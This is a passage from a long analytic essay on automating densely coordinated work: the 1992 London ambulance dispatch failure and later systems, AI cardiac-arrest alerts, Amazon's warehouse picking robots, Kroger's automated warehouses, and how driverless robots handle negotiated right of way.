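Ambulance dispatch requires dense coordination, because an ambulance that goes to one patient is unavailable to the next. In London, dispatchers used to do much of this work by talking to one another and to the crews. In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service handed most of their decisions to a computer. Delays grew within hours, and the service abandoned full automation the next day. Staff had used the same software in the preceding weeks, but they had been able to correct its mistakes. The service later automated less of the work and reached patients faster, though by 2017 it could no longer manage its busiest night using pen and paper.

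### Dispatch before the switch

The fullest account of the failure is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), by an ambulance chief executive, a computer auditor and a former industrial conciliator. They describe the earlier paper-based system. A call taker wrote the details on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague at the other end sorted the forms by area and looked for duplicates. An allocator then chose an ambulance, using radio reports from crews and the forms kept for each vehicle in an "activation box". A dispatcher telephoned the ambulance station, or a radio operator called the crew if they were already on the road.

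Manual dispatch was slow. Staff relied on memory to notice that two callers were reporting the same accident, and a call taker often had to leave the desk to find out what had happened to a late ambulance. An ambulance was supposed to be moving within three minutes of 95 percent of calls. London met this target for 66.4 percent of calls in 1990–91, according to Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament. Automation therefore replaced a manual system that already performed poorly, and everyone the authority's inquiry consulted wanted better technology.

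The service brought in parts of the new system during 1992. By autumn, call takers typed call details into a computer, which also printed them. Radio equipment reported each vehicle's location, and crews pressed buttons on a terminal to report their status, such as whether they had reached the patient. The computer could suggest an ambulance, but each of London's three divisions still had an allocator, who worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher. These teams corrected the computer's records by hand and overrode its suggestions when necessary.

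The software sometimes failed to find the nearest ambulance, and until October an error in a formula kept it from identifying every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

### The changes of 26 October

At 7 am on Monday 26 October, managers switched to the fully automated method they had originally planned.

| Part of the work | Before | From 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Screens, printed calls and activation boxes | Screens only |
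| Teams | Allocators worked with radio operators and dispatchers | Allocators worked apart from radio operators and from staff who resolved exceptions |
| Area | Three divisions | The whole of London |
| Choice of ambulance | Allocators could override the computer | Staff used only the computer's proposals |
| Who could send an ambulance | Allocators and their teams | Some call takers too, if the nearest was less than 11 minutes away |

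Managers also rearranged the control room, which separated staff from the colleagues they were used to solving problems with, and told staff to keep radio conversations to a minimum.

The authority's inquiry found that nobody had made a relevant change to the software in the preceding weeks and that it worked the same way before and during the failure. A new bug therefore can't explain why a system that had been tolerable the week before became unusable on Monday.

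### How wrong records turned into long waits

The computer did not get the almost perfect information it needed about where each ambulance was and what its crew was doing. Some radio messages were lost in places with poor reception or delayed at shift changes, when many crews logged on at once. Crews dealing with an emergency sometimes forgot to press a button, and some took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to.

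Suppose a crew left a hospital, ready for another patient, but the message reporting this did not get through. The computer would still list them as busy and might send an ambulance from several miles farther away. That second ambulance would be unavailable to patients near its own station. Before dispatch was automated, the radio operator could have heard that the first crew was free and told the allocator.

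Early on Monday, there were few calls and staff could cope with such errors. As calls increased, the inquiry found, the errors began to reinforce one another:

1. The computer had the wrong location or status for more and more ambulances.
2. It sent several ambulances to one patient, or sent one that was not the closest. This left fewer ambulances for everybody else.
3. Each mismatch between its records and events could produce an exception message for staff to resolve. Unresolved messages generated further messages, and calls that already had an ambulance reappeared on the waiting list.
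4. The growing lists slowed the computer down. Messages scrolled off the top of the screen before anyone had dealt with them, and the search for an ambulance took longer as the available ones became more distant.
5. Patients waited longer, so people rang again to ask where the ambulance was. These calls occupied the call takers and delayed new callers.
6. Frustrated crews became more likely to press buttons in the wrong order or take another vehicle, which made the computer's records worse still.

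A manager interviewed for McGrath's *In a Mood to Make Sense of Technology* remembered exception reports arriving in "pages and pages and pages". Another staff member recalled colleagues coming off duty in tears. Some call takers went back to paper because their screens had frozen, while others kept typing, so the control room no longer had a single way of working.

Attempts to relieve the pressure could backfire. At one point, staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. Limiting radio conversation improved communication on the usual measure, whether messages arrived, because more electronic instructions reached crews. But it also prevented crews and control room staff from correcting wrong or duplicate instructions.

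Ambulances carried fewer patients on each of the two days than the daily average for October, although managers had suggested that the days were unusually busy. The authority's inquiry found that calls were only 6 percent above average after adjusting for the extra repeat calls. Delays caused much of the additional work. This loop is more dangerous than an ordinary queue near capacity, where arrivals do not depend on how long people have waited.

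The average wait for someone to answer the telephone peaked at about 10 minutes on Monday. Ambulances reached fewer than 20 percent of callers within 14 minutes, against a standard of 95 percent, according to *Failure Of A Computer System*, Cunio's account of a seminar by Paul Williams, the inquiry's computer auditor.

On Tuesday afternoon, the service went back to printing calls and choosing ambulances locally. This worked reasonably well for a week with the same software. The service had also put more call takers on each shift, so the old methods were not the only reason for the recovery.

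### The crash on 4 November

Accounts often merge the failure of 26 and 27 October with the crash in the early hours of 4 November, when the computer stopped working altogether. On the two October days, it was slow at times but worked as its designers had intended.

About three weeks before the crash, a programmer had accidentally left in some code that used up a little memory every time the system sent out a vehicle, until none was left. The standby computer did not take over because the suppliers had set it up for the paperless system, and nobody had tested it with the printers that staff were using again. Staff listened to recordings of the calls to make sure they had missed none, then worked entirely on paper. Few people were calling at that hour, so the crash caused little disruption.

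This was an ordinary software fault, so it is not evidence about informal coordination. If anything, the semi-automated arrangement failed less severely, because staff could still fall back on printed forms and working relationships.

### Did the failure kill people?

Many accounts say that the failure killed 20 people or more. *Safety failure* (Anderson, 1998) says it "is believed to have led to the loss of about 20 lives". *Organisational Culture and Information Systems Implementation* (McGrath, 2003), a thesis based on long observation of the service, states as fact that 20 people died.

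The official findings do not support claims that the failure caused deaths. By the time the authority's inquiry reported in February 1993, coroners' courts had considered 26 cases involving the ambulance service since November 1991, nearly a year before the failure. They had not blamed the service for a death in any of them. The inquiry asked news organisations that had reported such deaths to make this clear.

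In a debate on the inquiry, Lord Desai cited a newspaper report that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown (Hansard, 1993). This number may be one source of confusion because it is easily mistaken for a count of victims, but giving evidence at an inquest does not imply responsibility for the death.

The delays may still have contributed to some deaths. A coroner may be unable to tell whether a patient would have survived if an ambulance had come sooner, and some inquests may not have finished by February. The safest conclusion is that the failure caused long and distressing delays, but nobody has established that it caused 20 deaths.

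### Bad management or lost repair?

There is a lot of evidence that managers ran the project badly. They accepted the lowest bid and gave the software contract to a small company with no experience of similar systems. Most of the suppliers they met questioned the deadline, but managers said it was not negotiable. They signed the contract in August 1991 and expected the whole system to be working on 8 January 1992. By the day of the switch, staff had submitted 1,513 problem reports, of which 81 were unresolved. Two of these were in a category that the service defined as severe enough to make the system unusable in operation until fixed.

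Nobody had tested the complete system under a full load, even though the service had abandoned an earlier dispatch system in 1990 because load tests showed that it would not cope. Many staff had also received their training long before they needed it. The government told Parliament that the inquiry had attributed the failures largely to the pace of installation.

A comparison of two consecutive weeks suggests that the service deteriorated because staff lost the ability to catch and correct errors. The software was equally bad in both weeks, but the new working arrangements made it "extremely difficult for staff to intervene and correct the system" only in the second, according to the authority's inquiry. The service recovered when it restored that ability.

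Interviews with staff suggest that the computer displaced some of the allocators' knowledge about crews. According to McGrath, allocators had developed a sense of where crews were likely to be and what they were doing. The forms in their boxes recorded only part of this, so a computer that copied the forms would have missed the rest. The staff were recalling events from years earlier, and nobody measured how often an allocator's hunch was right.

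Missing information was at least as important as the lost chance to correct errors. The inquiry believed that most wrong choices of ambulance came from wrong data about vehicles rather than from faults in the program that chose between them. Staff had been filling gaps in the data through conversation. With more reliable radios and better status reports, they would have had fewer errors to correct, and full automation might have survived.

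Some of the informal coordination was also of doubtful value. Ambulance stations and crews had been able to decide who went to an incident. Managers considered this outdated and wanted a computer that would impartially send the best-placed ambulance. They may have been right about the aim, but they were wrong to expect the computer to end the practice. Crews kept swapping vehicles and sending different ones from those the computer had chosen. A brief radio message had been enough to handle a swap under the paper system, but after automation a swap made the computer's records wrong.

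Bad management explains why there were so many errors. The errors accumulated so quickly because staff had lost the paper, the overrides and the radio conversations they used to correct them. Managers had decided to remove these, so the two explanations overlap. They made all these changes at once, so we can't tell which did the most damage.

Some other British ambulance services already used computers successfully to take calls and, in some cases, to track vehicles, which suggests that computers in general were not to blame for the failure in London. These services had got each stage working before adding the next. The inquiry found little wrong in principle with London's design and recommended trying again in stages, with the computer assisting human allocators until its data and proposals had proved reliable.

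### Back to paper, and a smaller system

London's ambulance service still performed poorly after it returned to paper. In the parliamentary motion *London Ambulance Service Response Times*, Prentice (1994) complained that ambulances had set off within three minutes for only 29 percent of emergency calls in December 1993, down from 35 percent a year earlier. In June 1994, Nasima Begum, an eleven-year-old girl with a kidney condition, died after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. The control room had added staff to handle the paper, but McGrath reports that it also became noisier and more crowded. The death persuaded many of the staff that adding people would not be enough.

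The next system, CTAK, was much less ambitious. The service's own programmers developed it with a group of control room staff, including some sceptics, and introduced it in January and February 1996. Staff had managed to postpone it from December because they did not want to learn a new system before New Year's Eve, the busiest night of the year.

CTAK automated little beyond call taking. Call takers typed the details and the computer found the map reference. Allocators could read the call as it came in, so runners no longer had to carry slips of paper across the room. Allocators still tracked ambulances with their boxes and chose which one to send, and staff still contacted crews by radio or telephone. If the computer failed, staff could easily go back to paper, because much of the room was already using it.

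Response times improved considerably after this.

| Emergency calls reached | Average in 1995 | Last quarter of 1996 | National standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 8 minutes | 16% | 36% | 50% |
| Within 14 minutes | 74% | 91% | 95% |

CTAK probably deserves only part of the credit. In 1995, the service had changed crews' shifts to match demand, moved staff between stations and increased the number of control room sectors from five to seven. It had also received extra money for crews and vehicles. Performance was already rising before the new system arrived. In June 1995, a health minister told Parliament that the percentage of calls reached within 14 minutes was "in the high 70s", up from 50 or 55 percent four years earlier (Hansard, 1995).

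Fitzgerald and Russo (2005), in *The turnaround of the London Ambulance Service Computer-Aided Despatch system (LASCAD)*, call the later implementation much more successful than the first. The recovery shows that part of dispatch can be automated without disrupting the rest, even in the same city and with many of the same staff. Leaving allocation to people may not explain the success, because CTAK also had a slower timetable, better equipment and more willing users.

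The improvement did not last. In May 1999, HSJ (1999), a health service magazine, reported missed targets and a dramatic rise in London's response times. Demand was growing, and the method that had worked in 1996 left open how the service would handle the increase.

Later changes gave computers a larger role, with some setbacks. In November 2000, the service added a program that led call takers through fixed questions to decide how urgent each case was. McGrath, who was in the control room that day, learned that the program had started at 9 am and failed almost at once. Staff used a card version of the same questions until the program was running again. They were anxious, and several compared the day with 1992, but the fallback worked because they had already been trained on the cards.

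In June 2011, the service tried to replace CTAK with a commercial dispatch system, CommandPoint. It caused so many problems that staff went back to paper until engineers could restore the old system. This was another failed launch, but it did not become a repeat of 1992 because managers had kept a way to return to the old system. Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012) reports that the service then ran three successful live tests before trying again in March 2012.

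### New Year's Day 2017

At 12.30 am on 1 January 2017, CommandPoint failed during the busiest few hours of the year. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the failure to an upgrade 18 months earlier, which had stopped a database from emptying its store of deleted items properly. Under heavy use, managing this store took up all the computer's resources. A minor fault had built up unnoticed until the whole system stopped, as had also happened on 4 November 1992.

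Staff had trained for this and switched to paper forms and a card index. But the service normally received 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 am and regularly received more than 2,500 on New Year's Day, and the paper system could not keep up. Neighbouring ambulance services were busy too and could give only limited help, so other agencies answered 494 of the calls. Engineers restored the computer within 90 minutes, but staff needed another four hours to enter the paper records and return to normal.

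The reviews found one patient who had died after a possible delay in treatment. The call taker had stayed on the line and raised the call's priority when the patient suddenly became worse, and an ambulance arrived 12 minutes later. The service declined to say, before a coroner had considered the case, whether the delay had affected the outcome. High demand would have delayed some ambulances that night even with a working computer.

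During a second period on paper, by contrast, London Ambulance Service found no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances, and it diverted no calls. The service had taken the system down overnight for maintenance on 26 April 2017, but the upgrade failed, so staff continued on paper until 1.30 pm.

So the manual fallback was adequate on an ordinary morning but not at saturation, when the computer was most likely to fail. A test on a quiet night would not have revealed this. Britain's air traffic controllers faced a similar limit when their flight-plan software failed in 2023.

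The outage also limits how far the lesson of 1992 applies. By 2017, London's ambulance service was receiving about 5,000 calls a day, at least twice as many as in 1992, and staff needed a computer to keep track of everything. By adjusting to one another, staff may still have made better decisions about particular patients, but they could not record calls and share information as quickly as the computer.

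### Machine alerts for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

More recent systems analyse the emergency call as well. In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping and the patient may die within minutes unless somebody starts chest compressions. The dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from what a frightened caller says, then explain what to do.

In a randomised trial published in 2021, Blomberg and colleagues tested whether a machine could help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. Their system transcribed emergency calls in Copenhagen as people spoke and looked for patterns that suggested an arrest. Between September 2018 and December 2019, it analysed about 169,000 calls and flagged 5,242. Dispatchers saw an on-screen alert for a random half of the flagged calls and no alert for the rest, and they still made the decisions themselves.

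| Flagged calls | Confirmed cardiac arrests | Recognised by the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| With an alert | 318 | 296 (93.1%) |
| Without an alert | 336 | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference was small enough to be due to chance. The machine alone had identified 85.0 percent of arrests across all calls, compared with 77.5 percent for dispatchers without alerts, but this advantage did not lead to a clear improvement when dispatchers and the machine worked together.

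One reason is that the machine mostly flagged arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway. Without alerts, dispatchers missed 32 of the 336 arrests in flagged calls, so even responding perfectly to every alert would have raised recognition by less than 10 percentage points. The machine's advantage over dispatchers across all calls therefore overstated how much it could help them.

False alarms were probably another reason. Only about one flagged call in eight was a confirmed arrest. Dispatchers together saw roughly five alerts a day, and they usually already suspected an arrest when an alert was correct. They therefore had little chance to learn when to trust an alert over their own judgement. Air traffic controllers have similar trouble with imperfect conflict warnings, although the danger for dispatchers was ignoring the machine rather than relying on it.

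The trial was too small to show whether alerts help. Dispatchers missed 6.9 percent of cardiac arrests with an alert and 9.5 percent without one. If that difference is real, alerts would prevent more than a quarter of the misses in flagged calls, which would make them well worth having. The trial also tested only one way of presenting an alert. A system that suggested a specific question, such as whether the patient was breathing normally, might have had more effect.

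Lost informal coordination explains little of this result, because dispatchers in the trial could still talk to colleagues and ignore the machine. The difficulty was getting dispatchers, who were already listening to the call, to change their decisions when the machine made a correct detection.

### AI that answers the telephone

AI can now talk to callers too, and emergency centres have started with the least urgent calls. In August 2025, TechCrunch reported that more than a dozen American centres were using a voice assistant from a start-up called Aurelian for non-emergency calls, such as complaints about noise or parking. The assistant transfers the caller to a person if it detects an emergency. The centres are short of staff, and the people who answer non-emergency calls often answer emergency calls as well.

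Routine calls, such as complaints about parked cars, are much easier to automate than ambulance dispatch. Such a complaint involves one caller and a report that somebody can read later. It doesn't take an ambulance away from anyone else, and a delay of several minutes does little harm. Success with these calls is good evidence that AI can conduct a routine conversation, but very weak evidence that it could allocate ambulances across a city.

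The two jobs are still connected, because a caller complaining about shouting next door may be describing an assault, and a caller with a minor injury may collapse. The assistant then has to recognise the emergency and transfer the call with enough information for a person to act. Vendors have most reason to advertise the number of calls it handles without help, but that number does not measure how often it fails to do this. A better measure would be the proportion of hidden emergencies it transfers, and how quickly, compared with human call takers who receive the same mix of calls.

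Automated call handling could improve dispatch without making any dispatch decisions. London had too few call takers in October 1992, and the wait for an answer contributed to the repeat calls that overwhelmed them. An assistant that told worried callers where their ambulance was could prevent some of these repeat calls if its information was correct. If it relied on records as poor as London's were, it would give callers the wrong answer, and they would ring again.

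## Is warehouse picking hard to automate because of coordination?

Warehouse picking, which means taking the goods for a customer's order out of storage, seems to be hard to automate mainly because the goods vary so much physically. Many pickers, shelves and orders can also delay one another, but if coordination were the main obstacle, robots should have most trouble with the traffic between shelves and workers. Amazon automated that traffic more than ten years ago, and has found it much harder to build a robot arm that can take one item out of a crowded shelf.

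### Moving shelves to people

In a traditional warehouse, pickers spend about 70 percent of their time searching and walking, according to *Efficient order picking methods in robotic mobile fulfillment systems* (2019). Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012 to remove most of this walking. Low, wheeled robots lift shelving units, called pods, and carry them to workstations at the edge of the storage area, where people take out the items.

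*Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023) describes the software that decides which items to take from which pods and where to send each pod. The software plans tens of minutes of work, carries out the first minute, and then plans again with the latest orders. The items in one order often arrive from different pods at different times, and the first ones wait on a wall of shelves for the rest. If a plan leaves too many orders incomplete, the wall fills up and holds back the pickers, which Amazon calls gridlock.

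Amazon's first version of the software selected the most urgent orders before checking which pods held the goods. A redesign that began in 2015 cut the distance robots travelled per item by 62 percent. Amazon then needed 31 percent fewer robots, which saved half a billion dollars.

Coordination between the pods is dense but formal, as in a container terminal run by fixed rules. Amazon's success with it, like that of automatic metros, suggests that density alone does not make automation fail. Amazon also avoided automating some informal coordination by placing pickers at workstations, where they don't have to squeeze past one another in a shared aisle or settle who waits.

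The new layout made another part of the job, taking items out of the pods, harder for a machine. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, explains that Amazon spreads each product almost at random over many pods, partly so that several workstations seldom need the same pod at once. This makes traffic easier to manage, but it also fills each compartment with unrelated objects that a robot arm has to work around.

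### How robots compare with people at the shelf

In 2015, Amazon held a contest for robots that could pick items from lightly packed shelves. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best robot picked about 30 items an hour and failed 16 percent of the time. People could do a more complex version of the task at about 400 items an hour.

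Ten years later, robots had almost reached human speed at a related job, stowing, which means putting new stock onto shelves. Amazon's staff do this by hand more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that opens the elastic bands across a compartment, pushes the contents aside with a thin metal plank, and feeds the new item into the gap. In March 2025, these robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. A person had already removed items that the robots couldn't handle, such as liquids, so the robots probably had a slightly easier mix.

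The robots succeeded in 85.9 percent of 100,000 attempts. In another 9.3 percent, they failed to insert the item but kept hold of it, so they could try again later. The remaining 4.8 percent ended in a defect, usually an item on the floor. At 224 successful stows an hour, that would mean each robot dropped about ten items an hour. They damaged goods in only 0.24 percent of attempts, but at that rate 14 billion attempts would damage about 34 million items. The deployment results compare robots with people on speed but not on defects, so they don't show which performed better overall.

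One person can feed three of these robots. At the March rate, the three would make 672 stows an hour, nearly three times what one person stows by hand, although this leaves out the staff who repair robots and pick up dropped goods. Hudson and colleagues also estimate that human stowers would work 4.5 percent faster if robots filled only the top rows, because nobody would need a stepladder.

Trade reports have been more favorable. Inbound Logistics (2025) describes the robot as slightly faster than the average person, which contradicts the March figures. In a separate test, the robot stowed 326 items an hour with software that had learned which placements were likely to succeed, and 308 with the standard software. But stowing is faster when shelves are emptier, so neither figure can be compared with the 243 that people achieved elsewhere.

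Picking is harder than stowing in one respect, because the robot must remove a particular item and can't choose whichever fits best. In *Vulcan Pick*, Park, Kulick and colleagues describe a robot that handled real orders for about six hours each weekday from October 2024 to March 2025. Software examined photographs of the shelves and sent the robot only requests that looked feasible. The robot then used a camera and a suction cup to pull the item out.

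| Picking requests, January to March 2025 | Number | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the robot | 6,561 | 100% |
| Robot tried to extract the item | 5,157 | 78.6% |
| Robot succeeded | 4,690 | 71.5% |

The robot succeeded in 90.9 percent of its attempts, the figure that Amazon emphasises, but it completed only 71.5 percent of the requests that reached it. Amazon designed the system to accept up to 80 percent of customer requests. If it accepted 80 percent and completed 71.5 percent of those, as in the trial, it would complete about 57 percent of all customer requests.

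Amazon says its Vulcan robots, which include both the stowing and the picking machine, can handle about 75 percent of the types of item it stores. This is different from the share of orders a robot could pick, because picking also depends on where an item sits. A robot might easily pick up a book at the front of a compartment but be unable to reach the same book behind a box.

### Which steps are hard?

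The two trials make it possible to separate the causes of difficulty, at least roughly.

| Step | Main obstacle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find the item and bring it to a workstation | Coordination, which software handles well | Robots travelled 62% less per item after the redesign |
| Recognise it | Perception | The picking robot could not identify the item in 3% of requests |
| Take hold of it and pull it out | Handling, with some perception | It found no safe grip or path in 8% of requests, and judged the item stacked or blocked in 7% |
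| Pack it among other goods | Handling | The stowing robot succeeded in 91% of attempts to use free space, but 67% when it had to push goods aside |
| Deal with missing, damaged or misplaced stock | Judgement and some coordination | People still check goods before feeding them to the stowing robots |

According to Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*, a robot working in these compartments can hardly avoid touching other goods, so Vulcan has sensors that measure how hard it pushes. Contact also makes the outcome less predictable, because soft toys bend, books open, and an item may drag its neighbour along. About a quarter of the picking robot's failed extractions brought out more than one item. Most of the other failures were missed picks, where suction was too weak or something blocked the way out.

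None of these failures occurred because the robot couldn't talk to a colleague. A person at the same workstation would also work mostly alone, looking into a compartment and moving things aside by hand. People are better at this because of their eyes, hands and experience with objects.

Stock problems are more likely to involve other workers. If a compartment doesn't contain the item on record, the mistake probably happened at somebody else's workstation. Workers may need to talk to find the cause, but the order often doesn't have to wait, because Amazon spreads each product over several pods and the software may be able to send for another copy. With this spare stock, even these problems require less dense coordination than the work in an ambulance control room.

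### What happens after a robot fails

A failed pick can still disrupt the rest of the warehouse. When the picking robot could not find a safe way to extract an item, the software released the pod and reassigned the request to a person. Park and colleagues warn that moving pods from robots to people could cause congestion. In their trial, about 285 of every 1,000 requests did not end in a successful robot pick. If each needed another pod trip, those trips would undo some of the savings that Allgor and colleagues achieved.

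Other failures cause more disruption than a second trip. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains that the robot can try again if an item stays undamaged in its container. An item on the floor, however, may obstruct other robots until a person removes it, and picking two items at once causes errors later in the process. Two robots with the same success rate could therefore have quite different effects on a warehouse's output.

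Much of the difficulty seems to come from missing information about the shelves. Before Amazon added the screening software, the picking robot failed to plan a pick for over 60 percent of requests. Screening reduced the failure rate to less than 20 percent without changing how staff worked together. Better photographs and predictions should reduce it further.

People also rescue the robots that carry the shelves. On a visit to one of Amazon's newest sites, a Fortune reporter saw a worker use a joystick to steer a malfunctioning mobile robot (Fortune, 2024). This is an official job with its own equipment. Unofficial fixes are harder to study, because a worker who straightens a shelf to prevent a bad pick leaves no record. These trials measured robots' performance, without the months of staff observation that researchers carried out in the London Underground's control rooms. Unofficial help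 may matter more than the trials' figures suggest, but there is little evidence either way.

Total output can also mislead. *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (Spider's Web, 2026), from a Polish technology site, reports that Amazon's robots speed up shipping but may also increase the pace of human work. If people work harder after robots arrive, part of the gain in output comes from their extra effort. A fair comparison of whole sites would have to measure hours, injuries and staff turnover as well as parcels.

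### Why did Kroger close automated warehouses?

Kroger, the largest grocer in the United States, partnered with the British company Ocado in 2018 to build warehouses where robots would pick and pack grocery deliveries. In November 2025, Kroger announced that it would close three of them in January 2026 and monitor the other five, according to TTNews' *Kroger Closes 3 Automated Fulfillment Centers*.

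Kroger gave financial reasons for the closures. Retail TouchPoints reports that it expected a charge of about $2.6 billion because of the closures and because the automated network was not meeting financial expectations. Kroger (2025) also expected its new plan to add about $400 million to online operating profit in 2026. The plan relied more on shops, which could deliver in as little as 30 minutes. It also relied more on outside delivery companies, as Mistry describes in *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*.

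The robots may still have picked groceries well. A nearby shop can deliver sooner than a distant warehouse, however fast the warehouse works. Automation is also expensive to leave idle. Suppose an automated warehouse costs $40 million a year to own, plus $5 per order, while shop staff can fill an order for $15. With 5 million orders a year, the warehouse costs $13 per order and saves money. With 2 million, it costs $25 per order, even if its robots work just as well. These figures are invented, but any site with high fixed costs faces the same problem.

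Ocado's business in Britain suggests that its technology can support a large service where there is enough demand. Retail Times' *Ocado Retail gains momentum, but investors remain skeptical, says GlobalData* (2026) reports that Ocado's online supermarket handled 554,000 orders a week in the first half of 2026, 12.8 percent more than a year earlier. In July, Ocado Group (2026) announced an automated warehouse for another European retailer. The retailer expects to open it at just over half capacity by transferring existing online orders, which reduces the risk of paying for an almost empty building.

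However, growing sales do not prove the technology is profitable. Investors doubt that selling it to other supermarkets will bring the returns Ocado once promised, according to Retail Gazette's *Ocado faces investor pressure as tech growth dream falters* (2026). Kroger's closures are best read as evidence that automated grocery picking can be a bad investment. Showing that the robots themselves performed poorly would require figures such as orders per hour, errors and breakdowns at a busy site.

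### Could robot foundation models close the gap quickly?

A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad data and that engineers can adapt to many tasks. Such models should suit warehouses, where one building may hold more than a million products and new ones arrive constantly. Engineers can't write a rule for each product, but a model that has learned how bags, boxes and bottles generally behave might handle a product it has never seen.

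Foundation models already help robots to see. The software that screens requests for Amazon's picking robot uses an adapted foundation model to estimate depth from ordinary photographs, even through the elastic bands. In October 2026, Scott Dresser, a vice-president at Amazon Robotics, said Amazon was also using foundation models to help Sparrow, an arm that handles individual items, cope with the variety of products.

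Learning may soon replace some of the hand-written rules for movement as well. Park and colleagues trained programs in simulation to turn camera images directly into movements. In early tests on real robots, these programs succeeded about as often as the hand-written rules. The programs could also recover when a pick was about to go wrong, for example when the item was at the bottom of a stack.

Each robot also produces data for improving the others. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, taught Amazon's Robin arm to predict which way of picking up a parcel would work. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that in a production test with about 1.16 million attempts for each method, learning raised the success rate from 92.28 to 93.73 percent. That eliminated nearly a fifth of the failures.

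Amazon expects the number of its robot arms to more than double during 2026, and Dresser expects wider use of Vulcan in 2027. Other companies are automating difficult handling too. Two-armed robots from Sereact now sort returned clothes for the fashion retailer Zalando in Germany and Poland, according to *Sereact’s two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe* (Popa, 2026). Sereact's chief executive calls returns the hardest handling problem in fashion logistics.

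The strongest reason for caution is that Amazon has installed so few robotic arms. By October 2026, it had more than a million robots, but only thousands were arms that could pick up goods or parcels. Even the AI robot it unveiled in June 2026, which responds to conversational instructions, is a mobile robot rather than an arm, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

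Some projects also fail soon after launch. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, an Amazon system that coordinated several robot arms. Four months later, Amazon added a note saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology.

Learned movements are also harder to correct than programmed rules. An engineer can often fix a faulty rule directly, but a learned program needs more training, which must not make the robot worse at handling other items. Park and colleagues are trying to recreate real failures in simulation so that robots can practise on them. If this works, robots could improve quickly even on rare problems.

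The detailed rates for Vulcan date from early 2025, so they probably understate what the best robots can do now. Rapid improvement would also help test the coordination explanation. If the difficulty is mainly physical, warehouse output should rise as robot arms learn to handle more goods. If the arms could pick items as well as people do, but warehouses still slowed down when arms replaced pickers, researchers would have good reason to look for unrecorded work that the pickers had been doing.

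## How do driverless cars cope when right of way is negotiated?

Driverless cars encounter informal coordination every day. When a double-parked van blocks a lane, drivers from both directions settle who goes first by slowing down, edging forward, flashing their lights or waving. Drivers merge into slow traffic in much the same way, and at the scene of a fire a police officer's hand signal overrides the road markings. The cars also use modern AI, so their failures can't be blamed on the weak algorithms of the 1980s and 1990s.

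Driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers, even at junctions, but they are worse at getting out of the way. Some have stopped in the middle of the street during a power cut, blocked fire engines and driven into emergency scenes.

### Why a robot freezes in a crowd

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied a simple version of this problem among pedestrians, which they called the "freezing robot" problem. In a dense enough crowd, the robot's path-planning program rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a needless detour.

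A forecast of where someone will walk gets vaguer the further ahead it extends, and a few vague forecasts can cover a whole room. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that even perfect forecasts of each person's path would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. If two people are walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, knowing exactly where they are heading does not create a gap between them. People get through crowds because they make room for one another and expect others to do the same.

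A planner that freezes treats each person's path as independent of everyone else's, including the robot's. Let r be the robot's path, f₁ to fₙ the paths of n people, and z everything the sensors have observed so far. The probability of any combination of paths is then a product of separate predictions:

p(r, f₁, …, fₙ | z) = p(r | z) × p(f₁ | z) × … × p(fₙ | z)

Trautman and Krause's method replaces this with one joint distribution over all the paths:

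p(r, f₁, …, fₙ | z) = (1/Z) × ψ(r, f₁, …, fₙ) × p(r | z) × p(f₁ | z) × … × p(fₙ | z)

The new term, ψ, is close to 1 if everyone keeps their distance and close to 0 if any two paths nearly collide. For each pair and each moment, it includes a factor of 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need, and α sets how strongly the model rules out near-collisions. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

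In an invented example, two people walk side by side down a corridor towards a robot, which can pass between them only if both step aside. Based on how people usually walk, the robot's planner gives each person a 30 percent chance of doing so. It predicts each person's movement separately, so it calculates the chance that both will step aside as 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. The planner therefore estimates a 91 percent chance of a collision if the robot enters the gap, and the robot stops.

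The joint model gives a weight of 1 to combinations in which everyone has room, and 0.01 to those that end in a collision. If the robot enters the gap, the probabilities become:

| What the two walkers do | Separate predictions | Weight | Product | Joint prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both step aside | 0.09 | 1 | 0.0900 | 91% |
| Only one steps aside | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.0042 | 4% |
| Neither steps aside | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.0049 | 5% |

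The planner then looks for the most probable combination of paths for the robot and the people around it. Suppose the robot, with nobody else around, would go ahead with probability 0.95 and wait with probability 0.05. Going ahead while both people step aside scores 0.95 × 0.09, or about 0.086. Waiting while neither steps aside scores 0.05 × 0.49, or about 0.025, so the robot starts to move.

This would be reckless if the robot never changed its plan. But if the walkers come closer without moving apart, the planner might lower its estimate of each one's chance of stepping aside to 5 percent. Waiting then scores about 0.045 and going ahead about 0.002, so the robot stops. Trautman rejected a simpler model in which everyone always gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

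### From a video to a crowded cafeteria

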